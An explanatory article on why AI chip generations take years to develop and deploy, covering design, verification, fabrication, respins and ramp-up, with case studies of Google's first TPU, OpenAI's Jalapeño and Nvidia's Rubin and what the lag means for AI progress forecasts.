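# Hardware lags software: why chip generations take years and what that means for AI timelines

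## What does it mean to say that hardware lags software?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, the hardware lag is how much longer the chip industry takes to produce better machines for running AI than developers take to produce new AI software. A company can train and release a new AI model within months. A new chip takes years to go from first design to large-scale use, a new manufacturing process takes longer, and a new kind of computing device can take decades. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, likewise describes AI as changing over months and hardware over years.

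Forecasters care about this lag because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Slow chip development might limit how fast AI can improve, however good the software becomes. But companies can also get more computing power by buying more current chips, and they can write software that needs less of it.

### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, in parallel. Training a model and running it afterwards (called inference) both consist largely of this arithmetic. Other processors can do it too, but at a higher cost. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that delivering the same AI application costs tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose chips than on newer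 AI chips.

Several companies share the work of making an AI chip. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Most of these companies have no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive component. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines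 that print the finest features on the silicon.

Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In late 2025 that was probably the memory makers, on Epoch AI's account.

### From a design to a working stock of chips

Designers first decide what the chip should do, then describe its circuits in register-transfer-level (RTL) code and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that code into a physical layout. They design for a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 or N2. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that the factory gives designers a kit with the information they need to design and check chips for its process. The finished layout therefore only suits that process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work.

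*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into thirteen stages. The ninth is tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. The factory then spends three to four months making the first wafers. Engineers test the resulting chips, and other teams build them into boards and servers. Finally, production rises from the first units to full volume, an increase called the ramp. The stages overlap heavily. For example, a timing failure in the physical layout can force engineers to rewrite circuits, and software teams start work on emulators long before the first chips exist.

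Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It can improve even as chips become more expensive. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The installed base is the stock of all AI chips in service at a given time. New chips join it and displace old ones only gradually. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build safeguards into AI chips, roughly estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a change to all leading designs. It adds 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch, a figure from Epoch AI, for the previous generation to drop out of frontier AI development, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years.

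### Three hardware cycles

"Hardware" covers at least three kinds of project, and they run on very different clocks.

| Project | What is new | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model, for comparison | Software only | Months |
| A new chip design on an existing process | The circuits and their arrangement | A few years |
| A new process with its factories | The transistors, the equipment and the production recipe | Up to about a decade |
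| A new kind of device | The physical way in which the machine computes | Decades |

Most news about AI chips is about new designs on an existing process. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a new design, but TSMC makes it on N3P, a variant of a process it already ran for other customers. By contrast, to move from N3 to N2, TSMC has to develop new transistors and equip factories to make them before any customer can use N2. New kinds of device include chips that calculate with light, or with analogue electrical signals inside the memory.

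The slower projects depend on the faster ones to be useful. An AI company can't benefit from a new process until someone has designed a chip for it, and a new device needs both a manufacturing process and a design that takes advantage of it. So a tool that halved the time needed to write and check RTL would speed up new designs considerably but new devices hardly at all.

### Development time and cadence

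Much of the disagreement about the hardware lag comes from confusing development time with cadence. Development time runs from the start of a chip project to a stated milestone, such as tape-out or volume production. Cadence is the interval between one product launch and the next. A company that needs four years to develop a chip can launch one every year if it runs four projects at once, each a year behind the last. In general, the number of projects under way is the development time divided by the cadence.

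Nvidia's plans fit this pattern. In June 2024, the company named Rubin as its 2026 platform and said it would upgrade its AI accelerators every year, as King and Savov (2024) reported in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*. When NVIDIA (2026) launched Rubin in January 2026, it cited an "annual cadence" and promised products for the second half of that year. So more than two years passed between the public naming of Rubin and its arrival with customers, and the design work must have started earlier. Meanwhile, the company was already planning Rubin's successors. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Nvidia introduces a new architecture only every couple of years and updates the product family in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap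 with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

Google's launch dates are just as poor a guide to how long its engineers take to design a chip. IAPS reports that Google deployed its first four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) 27, 15 and 15 months apart, but warns that the design projects may have overlapped or had pauses between them. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat describes Google's latest two chips as the culmination of a decade of development.

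Hardware can improve every year and still lag software, because each chip takes three or four years to develop. The release cadence determines how often buyers get something better, while development time determines how long a new idea, or a new demand from AI developers, takes to reach them. *Coco* (2026), a paper about a design assistant for Google's TPU architects, notes that a chip generation commits billions of dollars years before deployment and that the cadence of hardware is accelerating. An industry with long projects can deliver large gains every year, but it can't respond quickly, because next year's chip is already close to finished.

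A chip's development time depends on which milestones one measures between. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Jalapeño chip in June, it claimed in the summary that the chip took nine months "from design to production", but in the body of the announcement it gave nine months as the time from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and got about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025. They also expected production to ramp gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. That makes roughly three and a half years from first hiring to volume production.

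Typical trade-press figures have the same problem. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as normal for taking a leading-edge chip from concept to tape-out, while Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years for designing a custom chip from scratch. These figures may not conflict, since a concept can precede design work by many months. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) argues more generally that a ratio of hardware development speeds has no definite meaning unless the projects compared are similar in what the team delivers, how complex it is and what tests it must pass.

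### Effective compute

To see how much the lag could matter, it helps to split computing power into its parts. Researchers use the term effective compute for physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Written out:

effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share of performance used × software efficiency

The third factor is needed because no chip runs at its theoretical maximum. Its arithmetic units sit idle while data travels from memory or other chips. The fourth factor, software efficiency, relates training compute to effective compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes effective compute as the training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same model performance without the improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches last year's result with a third of the computation, software efficiency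 has tripled.

| Factor | Does it need a new chip? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No | Larger orders, if factories, memory makers and power supplies can meet them |
| Performance per chip | Yes, almost entirely | Switching to less precise arithmetic that the chip already supports |
| Share of performance used | Partly | Better low-level software on the same chip |
| Software efficiency | No | Better model architectures and training methods |

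Jalapeño shows why the third row is marked "partly". OpenAI says it designed the chip to move less data, so that real workloads come closer to the theoretical peak. That gain required new silicon. But Shan and colleagues also saw throughput at some settings more than double in less than two weeks on existing chips, as engineers improved the software. The team had written that software from scratch, so there were many easy improvements to make. This factor is also limited, because a chip that already runs at 40% of its peak can become at most 2.5 times faster this way.

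Suppose, for illustration, that over two years a company doubles its number of chips, raises the share of their performance it uses from 30% to 36%, and triples its software efficiency, all without changing chip generation. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.2 × 3 = 7.2. If the company then replaces a fifth of its chips with a new generation that has three times the performance per chip, average performance per chip rises to only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times the old level. The company gets the full threefold gain only when it has replaced the remaining chips.

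The product is a rate of work. Multiplying it by the length of a training run gives the total work for that run, which is why breakdowns of growth in training compute, such as the one IAPS cites, list longer training alongside more chips and better chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early calculation of this kind, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a total increase of 7.5 million times.

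That multiplication assumes the factors are independent, and they aren't quite. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C): with the new method, a developer needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old method achieved with C. If f grows with C, the method gives a larger gain on a large cluster than on a small one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and ten for an enormous one. Some of what looks like software progress would then depend on earlier growth in hardware.

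### The claim and the opposing view

The claim to test is that gains from better hardware arrive late and in steps, so that hardware improvement alone limits how fast AI can advance. The argument starts with performance per chip, the factor that almost always requires a new chip to improve. Designs already under way largely determine this performance for the next few years. Even if people or AI systems suddenly produced many good ideas, those ideas could not reach data centres until they had gone through design, tape-out, fabrication and ramp.

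The opposing view is that all of that can be true without limiting AI very much. In the years between chip generations, companies can keep buying current chips, engineers can get more out of each one, and researchers can find methods that need less computation. The hypothetical company above got its factor of 7.2 before the new chip arrived.

The dispute therefore depends on how far the other three factors can substitute for better chips, and *GATE* gives two reasons for doubt. Some training calculations have to happen one after another, and adding a second chip doesn't speed those up as a faster chip would. Algorithmic progress may also do more to make existing capabilities cheaper than to produce new ones, in which case software gains between chip generations would spread AI's existing abilities faster than they extended them. Buying more chips also has limits, because extra units of an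 old design need the same factories and scarce memory as a new one.

Chen and colleagues ask whether hardware or algorithms now drive AI progress. They answer, "Neither alone is sufficient", because new algorithms increasingly depend on what the hardware can do, and better hardware is of little use until algorithms adapt to it. Their claim concerns sustained progress over ten years, though. Software and larger chip orders might advance AI a lot in two years without sustaining progress for ten, so the claim could be right for a ten-year forecast but wrong for a two-year one.

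## Why does it take so long to get from a design to a working chip?

Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors. Part of that time goes to people making decisions and finding mistakes, part to computers simulating the design and working out its layout, and the rest to physical work in factories, which takes about the same time however good the design is.

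Chip companies rarely publish how long each step took, but *Epiphany-V* (2016) does so for a research chip with 1,024 processors, which the engineer Andreas Olofsson finished alone to stay within a fixed budget. It lists one month for architecture, three for RTL, one for integrating ready-made blocks, three for setting up the design tools and two for implementation, or ten months in total if the steps didn't overlap.

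Those are low figures for an AI chip. Olofsson's company had designed chips cheaply before, and one goal of this project was to make design a hundred times more cost-efficient. Large teams also lose time that one person doesn't, because engineers have to wait for each other's work. *Epiphany-V* puts the cost of a 100-person team in the United States at over $50,000 a day, whether or not the team makes progress. Still, the list roughly shows how the early work divides up.

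### Architecture and RTL

Architects start with targets for performance, power, area, cost and launch date. They then decide how many arithmetic units the chip should have, how much memory to put beside them and how fast data must move between the two. They compare options using performance models, simplified programs that estimate how fast a proposed chip would run a given workload. Computers can run many of these models in parallel, so the time this stage takes depends mostly on how quickly people can choose the workloads that matter and settle the trade-offs. As Wong and colleagues explain, managers also have to approve the project, find engineers who are finishing earlier ones, and tell suppliers early how many wafers and how much memory they will want.

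Next, engineers write the RTL, which specifies what happens on every tick of the chip's clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the RTL in most modern designs is custom. The rest comes from earlier projects or from companies that license standard parts such as memory controllers. This saves a lot of writing, but engineers still have to make the parts work together, so the speed of this step also depends on how fast people work.

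### Why verification dominates

Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what it should. *Design Conductor* notes that estimates often put it at over half of total spending. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of chip engineers, puts it at roughly half of project time, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of effort. By any of these measures, verification is the largest single job. Half of an 18-to-36-month project would be 9 to 18 months, though much of that overlaps with writing the RTL.

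The main difficulty in checking a chip design is the number of cases. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that checked a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years. An adder is also easier to check than most circuits, because it has no memory. Most circuits contain flip-flops, which store one bit each, and what the circuit does next depends on those bits as well as its inputs. A circuit with n flip-flops has up to 2^n states, so 300 flip-flops, a tiny part of any AI chip, allow about 10^90.

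Engineers therefore can't try everything, and the bugs that survive tend to appear only in unusual combinations of events, such as a buffer filling up at the same moment as another part of the chip sends a request. A software company could send out a fix for such a bug the next day, but a chip company can't alter a circuit once it has been etched into silicon. Sometimes engineers can avoid the fault by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Otherwise they need a respin, which delays the chip by months and requires new masks that cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. That is why it makes sense to keep testing a chip long after most software companies would have shipped.

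Engineers have three main ways to check a design:

- **Simulation** runs the RTL as a program on ordinary computers and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers usually define which inputs are legal and let the tool generate millions of random combinations. Simulation is flexible but very slow.
- **Emulation** loads the design onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, which then behave like the future chip. Wong and colleagues give a speed of about 50 million clock cycles per second, roughly a thousand times faster than simulation.
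- **Formal proof** uses mathematical methods to show that a property holds for every possible input and sequence of states, or else to find a counterexample.

For a chip with a 1.5 GHz clock, one second of operation takes 30 seconds to emulate at Wong and colleagues' speed but more than eight hours to simulate, so early software work, such as starting up an operating system, needs an emulator. Even emulation covers very little of a chip's working life. In April, Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had captured trillions of cycles in days on an FPGA system, and presented this as a breakthrough. A trillion cycles is about eleven minutes of operation at 1.5 GHz.

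Formal proof leaves no cases untested, but it works only on limited parts of a chip. Wong and colleagues recommend it for control logic and for the rules blocks use to exchange data, but say the tools run out of capacity on wide data paths. This is a problem for AI chips, which consist largely of wide arithmetic circuits.

A chip design can pass its checks and still be wrong. *Between Spark and Silicon* explains that a passing simulation covers only the cases the engineers ran. Some formal tools check a fixed number of steps, so a pass means only that no error exists within those steps. A full proof covers every case, but it doesn't show whether the engineers chose the right property to prove. The paper's example is the instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer on every clock cycle or only a certain average rate. If the designer and the tester both choose the wrong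 meaning, the design will pass every test despite the error.

Verification also has no natural end point. Teams track coverage, the share of the code and planned scenarios that their tests have exercised. According to Wong and colleagues, about 90% of test cases go quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of writing special tests. The team freezes the RTL when it has met its coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open. Any later change needs formal approval and new checks.

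Verification is slow because it takes a lot of both computation and engineers' time. One full set of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours, but a company can rent more servers and run the tests in parallel. When a test fails, an engineer has to work out whether the fault is in the chip, the test or the specification. Verification engineers are hard to find, so companies can't easily speed up this diagnosis by hiring.

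### Physical design and tape-out

Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, places each gate on the chip and draws the wires between them. Engineers plan the overall layout, choose settings and fix results that miss their targets. Those targets conflict. A signal in a 5 GHz circuit has 0.2 billionths of a second to reach its destination, and moving two gates closer together to meet that limit may crowd the wiring of a third. Before chip companies had tools that handled these steps together, a fault found late in the layout could force engineers to revise the RTL and verify it again, delaying a project by many weeks.

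Implementation took two months in *Epiphany-V*, which gives a rough idea of the time needed, though much of the three months spent on tools presumably served this stage as well. How long each attempt takes depends on computation, and people decide what to try next. Final checks confirm that the layout matches the intended circuit and obeys the factory's rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. Tape-out then only involves sending the factory a file.

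### Masks

A mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and the factory shines light through it to print that pattern on the wafer. Light blurs such small shapes, so software distorts the pattern to cancel the blurring. An electron beam then writes the distorted pattern onto the mask.

Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times* cites an industry survey in which a mask took an average of 7 days to turn around at 28nm and 13 days at 16nm and 20nm, with a little over 9 days expected at 10nm and 7nm. (Names such as "28nm" and "5nm" are labels for process nodes, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.) Both computation and physical writing take time. *Between Spark and Silicon* recounts that Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported speed-ups of 40 to 60 times in some mask calculations from faster computers. But a beam still has to write the mask, and the wafer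 has to go through the factory.

### Wafer fabrication

A factory builds a chip up in layers. For most layers it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film through a mask, and then etches, deposits, cleans and inspects. Because this sequence repeats so often, the industry measures speed in days per mask layer:

fabrication time = number of mask layers × days per mask layer

Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. For TSMC's 5nm process, a blog post from Cadence, one of the large EDA companies, gives estimates of about 70 to 75 masks. So:

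- at the fast end, 70 layers × 1 day = 70 days, or 10 weeks;
- at the slow end, 75 layers × 1.5 days = about 112 days, or 16 weeks.

Other estimates fall on both sides of this range. At 0.8 days per layer, 70 layers would take 56 days. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated, drawing on estimates from several factories, settles on 1 to 2 days per layer, probably nearer 2, for a total of up to 150 days. It also cites a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wong and colleagues also give a figure of 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. Ten to 16 weeks is a reasonable middle estimate, though a particular chip could fall outside it. Newer processes may well take longer, since SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's original 3nm process used extreme ultraviolet light for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as 5nm.

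The wafer spends most of this time waiting. On the forum SemiWiki, jms_embedded divided published cycle times by the usual ratio of total time to processing time, and estimated that processing takes 5 to 16 hours per layer. For 70 to 75 layers, that implies 15 to 50 days of processing. The estimate is rough, but it agrees with the experts in *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, who name waiting as the largest part of cycle time.

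The waiting comes from the way factories use their machines. The machines are extremely expensive, so owners keep them busy, and a busy machine usually has a queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue with random arrivals and processing times, the average time at a machine is

time at the machine = processing time ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is in use. At 50% use a job takes twice its processing time, at 80% five times and at 90% ten times. Real factories schedule their work and do better than this, but delays still rise steeply as they approach full capacity. Wafers also travel in lots of 25, and no wafer moves on until the whole lot has finished.

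A customer in a hurry can pay for a "hot lot", which goes to the front of each queue. Wong and colleagues say this saves several weeks. It can only work for a few customers at a time, because every lot that jumps the queue delays the others. The factory could speed up all its wafers by running its machines less intensively, but it would then make fewer chips, and during a shortage buyers want more. Paying more cannot shorten the 15 to 50 days of processing.

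Better machines can reduce the number of layers. Cadence's post suggests that 5nm would have needed over 100 masks without extreme ultraviolet machines, which do in one exposure what older machines do in several. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, removing 25 or 30 layers saves about 3.5 to 6.5 weeks. But that required a new kind of manufacturing equipment, which chip designers couldn't have produced by working faster.

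### Packaging and bring-up

After fabrication, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and mounts the good ones in packages. Machines and materials limit the speed of this stage, which the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated could take up to six weeks. AI chips are among the harder cases because they also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

Bring-up begins when engineers first power the chip. They test it on special boards, measure its signals and look for behaviour that differs from the design. How long this takes depends on what they find, so a typical duration wouldn't mean much. Google went from first tested silicon to production use of its first TPU in 22 days, The Register (2016) reported, citing a post by the engineer Norm Jouppi. But a new chip may not start at all, and engineers must then find out why before they can test anything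 else.

Skilled engineers can speed up this debugging, but they can't shorten reliability tests, which take a fixed amount of time. They run chips at high temperatures, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to see which fail early. Tests of aerospace or car parts can take up to 1,000 hours.

### What a respin costs, and how often chips need one

In a minor respin, engineers change some of the metal wiring near the top of the chip and replace only a few masks. The factory adds these layers last, so a company that has stored half-finished wafers can skip the earlier steps. Pericom, a maker of much simpler chips, reported in 2013 that it could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. In a major respin, engineers take the design back through RTL, verification and physical layout, and usually need a full set of new masks.

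Based on the figures above, the factory part of a major respin at 5nm takes an estimated 17 to 24 weeks, or about four to five and a half months: one to two weeks for masks, 10 to 16 for wafers and up to six for packaging and test. A hot lot would be faster. The estimate excludes the additional time needed to find the fault, correct it and verify the correction.

Chips also commonly need a respin, a revised version made to fix problems in the first. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2026) reports a survey of engineers and managers by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group. Of the 320 who worked on ordinary chips rather than reprogrammable ones (FPGAs), only 5% had first-silicon success, meaning that the first version of the chip could go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, gives 24% for 2022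 and 32% for 2020.

The fall is probably real, but its size is less certain. Five percent of 320 people is 16 people. The researchers changed their recruitment method in 2024, which makes the older figures a poor comparison. The 2026 sample also includes many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. And Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when customers worry about bugs. Foster says the study doesn't establish a cause, but he points to the growing amount of software, security and power management that engineers must check along with the basic logic.

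A chip without first-silicon success isn't necessarily a failure, either. The first version may run well enough for software teams to use while engineers prepare the second, and most companies budget time for more than one version. Still, the figure means that a schedule with only one trip through the factory is usually too optimistic. The survey also found that most projects in 2026 were behind schedule, according to Siemens EDA, whose summary gives no percentage. In 2024, 75% were behind schedule.

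Companies new to chip design may have more trouble than established chip companies. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline in first-silicon success to 2024 was especially pronounced among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. Several of the main buyers of AI chips belong to this group.

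Extra verification can deliver a chip sooner by making a respin less likely. *Between Spark and Silicon* writes the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus each possible fault's probability multiplied by the delay it would cause. As an invented example, suppose a respin adds five months and a team has a 60% chance of needing one, so the expected delay is three months. If another month of verification lowers the chance to 30%, the expected delay falls to one and a half months, and the chip arrives half a month sooner on average. The paper doesn't claim that current AI tools reduce respins.

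### Published timelines compared

Google's first TPU shows how fast a chip project can go when almost everything works. Sato and Young (2017) write in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that Google considered building a special chip for neural networks as early as 2006. The need became urgent in 2013, when the company realised that growing use of neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres. Google then designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. OSnews dates the start to late 2013. That fits Jouppi (2017), who writes in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* that the chips had been running in Google's data centres since 2015.

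Google did this while still hiring the team. Several choices made the job easier. The chip only had to run trained models, and Sato and Young say that its control logic, which is harder to design than repeated arithmetic units, took up less than 2% of its area. Google put the chip on a card that fitted into a disk slot in its existing servers. It also used a 28nm process, which needs 40 to 50 mask layers. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, that takes 40 to 75 days in the factory, compared with 70 to 112 days for 5nm.

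Google also shipped the first silicon without changing a mask, which took luck or great care. Even if a major respin had added only three or four months, the 15-month project would have taken 18 or 19.

*Defying Moore*, a *Communications of the ACM* article that proposes an AI chip called Galileo, gives the other timeline, about 18 months from RTL to bring-up. Nobody had built Galileo, and the 18 months is what the researchers consider typical for a chip on an advanced process. They use the figure to argue that a new chip is a "manageable effort" that doesn't take years, so they had some reason to favour a short estimate.

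| Timeline | Start | End | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | Start of the project, late 2013 | Use in Google's data centres, 2015 | 15 months | One real chip, no respin |
| *Defying Moore* | RTL | Bring-up | About 18 months | A typical schedule |
| *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), a paper on hardware for machine learning | Start of the project | Installation in a production data centre | 18 to 24 months | General experience |
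| *Design Conductor* | Not stated | Arrival on the market | 18 to 36 months | A common industry estimate |

The TPU project was faster than the Galileo schedule by more than the three-month difference between their totals, because Google's 15 months include the architecture work before RTL and the installation after bring-up, and the Galileo figure includes neither. OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño are harder still to compare, since they end at tape-out. A year and a half to two years is plausible for a fairly simple chip from an experienced company, and three years for a complex one that needs respins.

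### Which steps could go faster?

Better engineers or AI design tools could shorten most of the work before tape-out, but the factory steps would remain. At 5nm, those steps take about four to five and a half months. Repeating them for one major respin would bring the total to roughly eight to eleven months, even if design, verification and debugging took no time. That would be a large improvement for a project of 18 to 36 months, but still far slower than a software update.

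| Step | Published duration | What sets the pace | Could faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and performance modelling | 1 month for Epiphany-V | People | Yes |
| RTL | 3 months for Epiphany-V, plus 1 for ready-made blocks | People | Yes |
| Verification | About half of project time, overlapping with other steps | People and computation | Yes, as far as computing capacity allows |
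| Physical design | 2 months for Epiphany-V, plus part of 3 months on tools | Computation and people | Partly |
| Tape-out | A file transfer | Nothing | No need |
| Mask making | About 7 to 13 days | Computation, then physical writing | Only the computation |
| Wafer fabrication | About 10 to 16 weeks at 5nm | Physical processing and queues | Hardly, apart from better scheduling |
| Packaging and test | Up to 6 weeks | Physical processing | Hardly |
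| Bring-up | 22 days from first tested silicon to production use for the first TPU | People and fixed-length tests | Debugging yes, reliability tests no |
| Major respin | About 4 to 5.5 months in factories, plus the redesign | Mostly physical processing | The redesign yes, the factory time no, but better verification could avoid the respin |

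## How long until a new chip is in service in large numbers, and do yearly launches remove the lag?

After first silicon, customers may wait another year or more before they can use a chip on a large scale. Nvidia shipped its first production Rubin systems about ten months after tape-out. OpenAI's Jalapeño is on course to take about 26 months from tape-out to high volume. Yearly launches don't remove this delay. The main design decisions in each chip are still about three years old by the time it is common in data centres.

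### What happens after first silicon

Engineers call each version of a chip a stepping and label it with a letter and a number, starting with A0. A new number usually means a minor respin, while a new letter usually means a major one. All of Jalapeño's August 2026 test results came from A0 chips, but the factory was already making B0. Shan and colleagues report that B0 delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt and gives engineers much better records of what happens inside the chip. A new stepping can improve a chip as well as repair it, but the new version still has to be manufactured. At the factory speeds given earlier, wafers started in August would become packaged chips between about November and January.

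Meanwhile, other engineers qualify the chip, which means running reliability tests on many samples until they have good evidence that production chips will last for years. OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that it was still doing this in August. Shan and colleagues add that the company will collect reliability data with its data centre partners through January.

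Nvidia also has to order high-bandwidth memory long in advance for every processor it plans to sell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed most of the increase to multi-year memory contracts.

Next, engineers have to make the chips work together in racks. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips, connected by more than 8,000 pairs of copper wires. A second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that manage the work. A fault in any of this equipment can delay a working chip. OpenAI reduced the risk by choosing a well-established AMD processor. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, explained in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the team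 wanted to finish the design fast and that Nvidia's newer Vera processor was less mature.

Software takes time as well. Programmers have to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip, and each new family of models needs new ones. OpenAI says that three models weren't in its original production plan for the Jalapeño chip, and that its team, using AI to write code, took up to two months to get them running well on it.

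Finally, the factories raise output and customers install the systems. Nvidia says its large cloud customers put Rubin into production in about one month, half the time the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, took. Early production tends to be expensive. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October, and Observer reports that the company expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow.

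### Jalapeño: nine months out of 42

Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, while OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out. If both periods end at the same tape-out, initial design began around February 2025, which leaves seven months before it for hiring and early planning. That date fits OpenAI's statement that it started using o3-mini on the chip's design in early 2025.

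By August 2026, the Jalapeño team had spent only about three months on bring-up, so the first chips probably reached the lab around May. That is six months after tape-out, slightly more than the four to five and a half months estimated earlier for the factory steps at 5nm. Jalapeño uses a newer process and the latest memory, so some extra time isn't surprising. Shan and colleagues expect the last stage, the ramp, to continue through 2027.

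Counting from the start of July 2024 to the end of December 2027 gives 42 months:

| Period | Main work | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to January 2025 | Hiring and early planning | 7 | 17% |
| February to October 2025 | Initial design to tape-out, OpenAI's "nine months" | 9 | 21% |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Fabrication, packaging and delivery to the lab | 6 | 14% |
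| May to July 2026 | Bring-up | 3 | 7% |
| August to December 2026 | Qualification, second stepping, software and planned first deployment | 5 | 12% |
| January to December 2027 | Ramp | 12 | 29% |

The boundaries are approximate, and the last two rows are partly forecasts. Still, the nine months make up only about a fifth of the total. Halving them would save four and a half months, or about 11% of the time to large-scale use. The 26 months after tape-out make up 62%.

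Part of the long ramp may be a commercial choice. OpenAI is a new chip company with a new supply chain and limited data centre power, so it might not want full volume as soon as the chip works. An established company could move faster with the same design. But Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño's 16 months to tape-out extremely fast, and the chip had only one main customer to satisfy.

OpenAI planned to put its first Jalapeño chips into its own computing fleet by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported that Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, also expected commercial use by then, while OpenAI said real volume would come in 2027. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would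 lease. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and OpenAI had apparently not yet announced that any of the chips were serving customers.

Shan and colleagues put the power draw of the two racks, with their 128 chips, at about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts would power 625 such systems, or 80,000 chips, and 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips. The true numbers would be lower because cooling also uses power.

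### Rubin: on time, but slower than planned

Nvidia named Rubin in June 2024 as its platform for 2026. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia taped out the packaged design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI did the same with Jalapeño. After Rubin's launch in January 2026, Nvidia listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the cloud companies that would deploy it first. Early test results published in July came from engineering samples at the cloud company CoreWeave, and by 25 August the first systems were starting to ship to customers.

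The next day, Nvidia described Rubin as "now in full production". That phrase is a poor guide to volume, because Nvidia had already used "full production" in January, more than half a year before it recorded production shipments.

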